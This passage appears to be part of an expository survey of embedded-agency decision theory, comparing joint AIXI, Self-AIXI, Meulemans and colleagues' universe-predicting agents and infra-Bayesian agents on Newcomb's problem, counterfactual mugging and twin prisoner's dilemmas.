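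As with AIXI, the causal agent can still benefit from a contract signed early enough. Everitt and colleagues let the agent pay $300,000 to sign a contract that fines it $2,000 for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The causal agent signs if Omega has not yet made its prediction. The fine makes taking one box the better choice, so Omega predicts it, and the agent ends up with $700,000 instead of $1,000. The evidential agents take one box without a contract, so they avoid the fee.

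Everitt and colleagues judge a decision rule by how much utility it yields. Because the evidential rules do worse in the kitten case and the causal rule does worse in Newcomb's problem, Everitt and colleagues conclude that none of these rules is the final answer.

### Predicting actions and percepts together

Wyeth and Hutter studied the most direct way to include AIXI in its world. Ordinary AIXI predicts percepts and treats its actions as inputs. Their agent, joint AIXI, treats the whole alternating sequence of actions and percepts as the output of one unknown program. It predicts this sequence with a universal prior and plans the actions that look best by those predictions.

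Joint AIXI follows the action-evidential rule, because each action changes the weights of its hypotheses. Suppose it considers two programs equally likely. In one, the agent presses the left button 90 per cent of the time and always receives a reward of 1. In the other, it presses left 10 per cent of the time and never receives a reward. The button does not affect the reward in either program. But given that the agent presses left, the probability of the rewarding program is 0.9, so its expected reward is 0.9 for pressing left and 0.1 for pressing right.

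Joint AIXI's actions come from a calculation harder than any that the programs in its prior can do, so the usual guarantee that a universal prior learns to predict a sequence doesn't apply. Wyeth and Hutter considered the worst case, in which an adversary chooses the actions. In their simple test environment, the agent chooses 0 or 1 in each cycle and receives that number as its reward.

Ordinary AIXI learns this environment from any sequence of actions. If its prior gives the copying program a weight of 1/1,000, the probability it assigns to the whole series of correct rewards never falls below 1/1,000, which leaves little room for repeated errors. For joint AIXI, this probability falls toward zero on at least one sequence of actions, which is not computable. On that sequence, the agent never becomes reliably certain that the next reward will match its action, though a person would soon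 notice the pattern. This result follows from a theorem that Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane published in 2011.

Normalizing the prior partly fixes this. Some programs stop producing output, so the probabilities a universal prior gives to the possible next symbols can add up to less than 1. Normalization scales them up to add up to 1. For example, probabilities of 0.6 for a reward of 1 and 0.2 for a reward of 0 become 0.75 and 0.25. Wyeth and Hutter proved that with normalization, joint AIXI's predictions approach certainty about the next percept in any deterministic environment, even if an adversary chooses the actions. They doubt that this extends to environments with randomness, but the question is open. They would also like to show that the agent learns quickly, as AIXI does.

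A real agent chooses its own actions, without an adversary choosing them, so joint AIXI may never produce the sequences that mislead it. Nobody has proved that it avoids them, so it is unknown whether joint AIXI learns to behave well in ordinary environments when it acts for itself.

### Agents that predict their own policy

With a reflective oracle, the agent's actions come from a program already in its prior, so the ordinary learning guarantees apply again. This also helps Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023. Self-AIXI assigns probabilities to the policies it might be following, separately from its probabilities for environments. For each available action, it estimates the total reward from taking that action now and then behaving as it expects itself to. It takes the action with the highest estimate, without planning its whole future.

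Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI's behaviour approaches AIXI's under certain assumptions, one of which is that the policies it considers include the one it actually follows. They gave no example that met this condition, but reflective oracles have since provided one. In *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, Wyeth (2025) objects to another assumption, which he thinks nearly assumes the conclusion.

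Wyeth illustrates this with an example from Diffractor. An agent that swims well wants to reach another island. It can jump into the water and swim across, but after jumping it could also choose to sink. Suppose reaching the other island is worth 1, staying is worth 0.5 and drowning is worth 0. If the agent thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that it would swim after jumping, jumping is worth 0.4, so it stays. Because it never jumps, it never finds out that it would have swum. The assumption he criticizes amounts to letting the agent know beforehand that it would swim.

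An agent that planned all its actions in advance would plan to jump and then swim. But such an agent assumes it will control its later actions. Wyeth describes a robot cleaning up a nuclear disaster, where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep going back into those rooms, each time planning to behave properly. An agent that predicts its own behaviour can learn that it misbehaves there and stay out. A UDT1.1 agent also chooses its actions as one plan, so it avoids the swimmer's difficulty but needs a prior that allows for such malfunctions.

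Wyeth's own agent uses a reflective oracle, predicts its policy and its environment jointly, and, like Self-AIXI, plans one step ahead. He argues that, given a reflective oracle, predicting the two separately yields the same probabilities as predicting them jointly, up to a constant factor. Self-AIXI can therefore roughly learn that it is part of its world, and the joint agent can learn that it isn't. He also tried to prove that an agent acts almost optimally if it is confident enough that it will keep following its own rule. He has since marked the proof as broken, because an agent can underestimate the value of actions it never takes.

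Neither agent pays Omega in a single counterfactual mugging, because after the coin lands tails, each agent's estimate of future reward includes the $100 it would lose but not what Omega would have paid on heads.

### Cooperating with a twin

Meulemans and colleagues, a group mostly at Google that includes Hutter, developed joint prediction into a theory of how such agents treat one another. Their agent's hypotheses are "universes", each of which generates both the agent's actions and its percepts, and the agent updates on both. It evaluates an action by what it expects given its history and that action, so it follows the action-evidential rule.

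Such an agent can cooperate with its twin. In the prisoner's dilemma above, suppose it thinks the twin will make the same choice with probability *m*. The expected value of cooperating is 3*m*, and that of defecting is *m* + 5(1 − *m*) = 5 − 4*m*. The agent therefore cooperates if *m* is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent.

The universal prior gives the agent a reason to expect similar agents to behave alike. Suppose the shortest description of its policy takes 100 bits, and the shortest description of an environment containing another agent with the same code takes 110. If one description can cover both in 115 bits by including the code only once, their joint weight is about 2⁻¹¹⁵. If the agent treated its policy and its environment as independent, the weight would be 2⁻²¹⁰. Meulemans and colleagues proved that a universal prior over such universes always links policies to environments, and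 that the link can be arbitrarily strong.

The agents must also be able to predict one another consistently. Meulemans and colleagues proved that a suitable predictor exists, which they call a reflective universal inductor. It can make predictions about universes whose inhabitants use the same predictor, and it is an alternative to a reflective oracle. If the agents' priors include the universe they are in, their behaviour approaches a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent does almost as well as it can according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices relate to other agents' choices.

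These beliefs may be wrong about actions the agent never tries. AIXI kept pressing left under the dogmatic prior because it expected punishment in Hell for any departure. An embedded agent can stick to a bad policy even without expecting punishment, because it would take any departure as a sign that it lives in a universe with low rewards. Meulemans and colleagues showed that suitable beliefs of this kind can make any deterministic policy look best.

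They present their theory as a way to get much of the benefit claimed for functional decision theory (FDT) without supposing mathematical falsehoods. Their agent is uncertain which policy it is running and treats each action as evidence about which policy that is. This is one answer to Schwarz's logical objection, provided that the agent never becomes completely certain of its next action. They set aside FDT and the policy-evidential rule because they found both hard to formalize in their setting and unlike how current AI models make predictions.

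Meulemans and colleagues prove their results on mutual prediction under the assumption that all the agents share one oracle or inductor, which makes the agents' expectations consistent in advance. Agents in a commitment race may not share one. Meulemans and colleagues leave removing this assumption to future work.

### Why conditioning on the history rules out payment

The twins' cooperation depends on neither having seen the other's move. Suppose they move in turn, and the second sees that the first has cooperated. The second twin's choice is no longer evidence about the first's, so it defects to get 5 instead of 3. The first twin foresees this and defects, and both get 1. An updateless agent compares policies that cover both roles, so it can choose to cooperate when moving first, and to cooperate when moving second if the first twin did. This policy gives each twin 3.

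The same thing happens in counterfactual mugging. An embedded evidential agent can learn a lot about the world from its own action, but only about matters its history has left open. Unless the agent thinks it may be inside Omega's simulation, seeing tails leads it to rule out every universe where the coin landed heads, and no action can make it consider those universes possible again.

Repeated muggings give the agent another reason to pay, but an unreliable one. Suppose Omega tosses a new coin each week and bases its prediction on the agent's type. Payers pay after tails 99 per cent of the time and refusers 1 per cent of the time. The agent starts out thinking that it is equally likely to be either. The coin has just landed tails, and only one more toss remains. Paying now makes the agent more confident that it is a payer, and so more hopeful of $10,000 if the last coin lands heads:

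| Earlier payments | Chance of being a payer if it pays now | If it refuses now | Resulting gain in expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 1% | $4,900 |
| 1 | 99.99% | 50% | about $2,500 |
| 2 | almost 100% | 99% | about $50 |

After two payments, the agent is already so sure of its type that it refuses to pay another $100. Its willingness to pay depends on how uncertain it is about its type. An updateless agent pays every time because it evaluates the policy that Omega predicts.

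### Keeping track of the branch not taken

Wyeth and Hutter left UDT and infra-Bayesian physicalism outside the scope of their work. They regard both as more extreme departures from AIXI. Infra-Bayesian physicalism is a later extension of infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy and Appel began publishing in 2020. In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and the agent picks the policy that does best in the worst case across that set.

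A set can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. For example, one hypothesis could specify that every reward copies the preceding action but leave open how the agent chooses its actions. Joint AIXI had difficulty because its programs had to account for both the rewards and the agent's choices.

A set of distributions can also represent an environment that depends on the agent's policy. For counterfactual mugging, the set contains one distribution in which Omega has predicted payment and another in which it has predicted refusal. A fictional rule gives the agent an enormous reward, which Kosoy and Appel call Nirvana, if it acts against the prediction. An agent that always assumes the worst never counts on this reward, so it evaluates each policy as if Omega had predicted it correctly. Paying is then worth $4,950 and refusing is worth nothing.

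The agent keeps to this answer after seeing tails because of how it updates. Instead of discarding the heads branch, it keeps the tails branch at its original weight of 1/2 and adds a constant for the expected reward in the branch it did not reach:

| Omega predicted | Constant from heads | Total if the agent pays | Total if it refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | 5,000 | 5,000 − 50 = 4,950 | Nirvana |
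| Refusal | 0 | Nirvana | 0 |

The worst case is 4,950 for paying and 0 for refusing, the same as before the toss, so the agent pays. Without the constants, the worst case for paying would be −50, and the agent would refuse.

This solution has several drawbacks. The agent no longer has a single probability for every event, and its caution can make it turn down reasonable bets. If it knows only that the chance of rain is between 30 and 70 per cent, it rejects an even bet on rain and also an even bet against it. An agent with a single probability would never have a reason to reject both. The update also depends on what the agent values and what it would have done in the other branch, so its beliefs are no longer separate from its goals and plans. The sets can also become large. If a prediction covers what the agent would do after ten different observations, with two possible actions for each,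 this method needs 1,024 distributions.

Nirvana also works only if the agent has some chance of proving the prediction wrong. Suppose Omega uses a coin with two heads, and pays $10,000 if the agent would have handed over $100 after tails. UDT recommends a policy of paying. The infra-Bayesian agent assumes that Omega predicted refusal, and the coin never lands tails to test this, so it sees both policies as worthless. Even a one in a thousand chance of tails would make paying the better policy.

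A similar limitation applies to an agent that gives several hypotheses prior weights and assumes the worst within each. Suppose the heads-world and the tails-world are separate hypotheses, as in the earlier case where seven bits of program length could change whether the agent paid. Nothing in the heads-world tests the prediction, so the agent assumes the worst and expects to receive nothing there, whatever its policy. Paying then only loses it $100 in the tails-world, so it refuses regardless of the programs' lengths. It pays only if a single hypothesis contains both results of the toss.

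The same feature protects it from Demski's lizards. If Lizard World is a separate hypothesis, the agent never receives Earth's observations there, so nothing in that world tests what it would do on Earth. It assumes that the lizards will withhold their reward whatever it does, so they don't influence its behaviour on Earth.

Wyeth considers infra-Bayesianism more promising than UDT as a theory of agents with limited computing power. He thinks a satisfactory UDT would have to solve much of computational complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to compute. According to him, the best current proposals are claimed to outperform every polynomial-time method, but they take exponential time themselves. Infra-Bayesian researchers instead look for algorithms with provable guarantees and don't assign probabilities to the results of unfinished calculations. He cautions that such guarantees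 describe only the algorithms researchers have found, and a superintelligent system might have found better ones.
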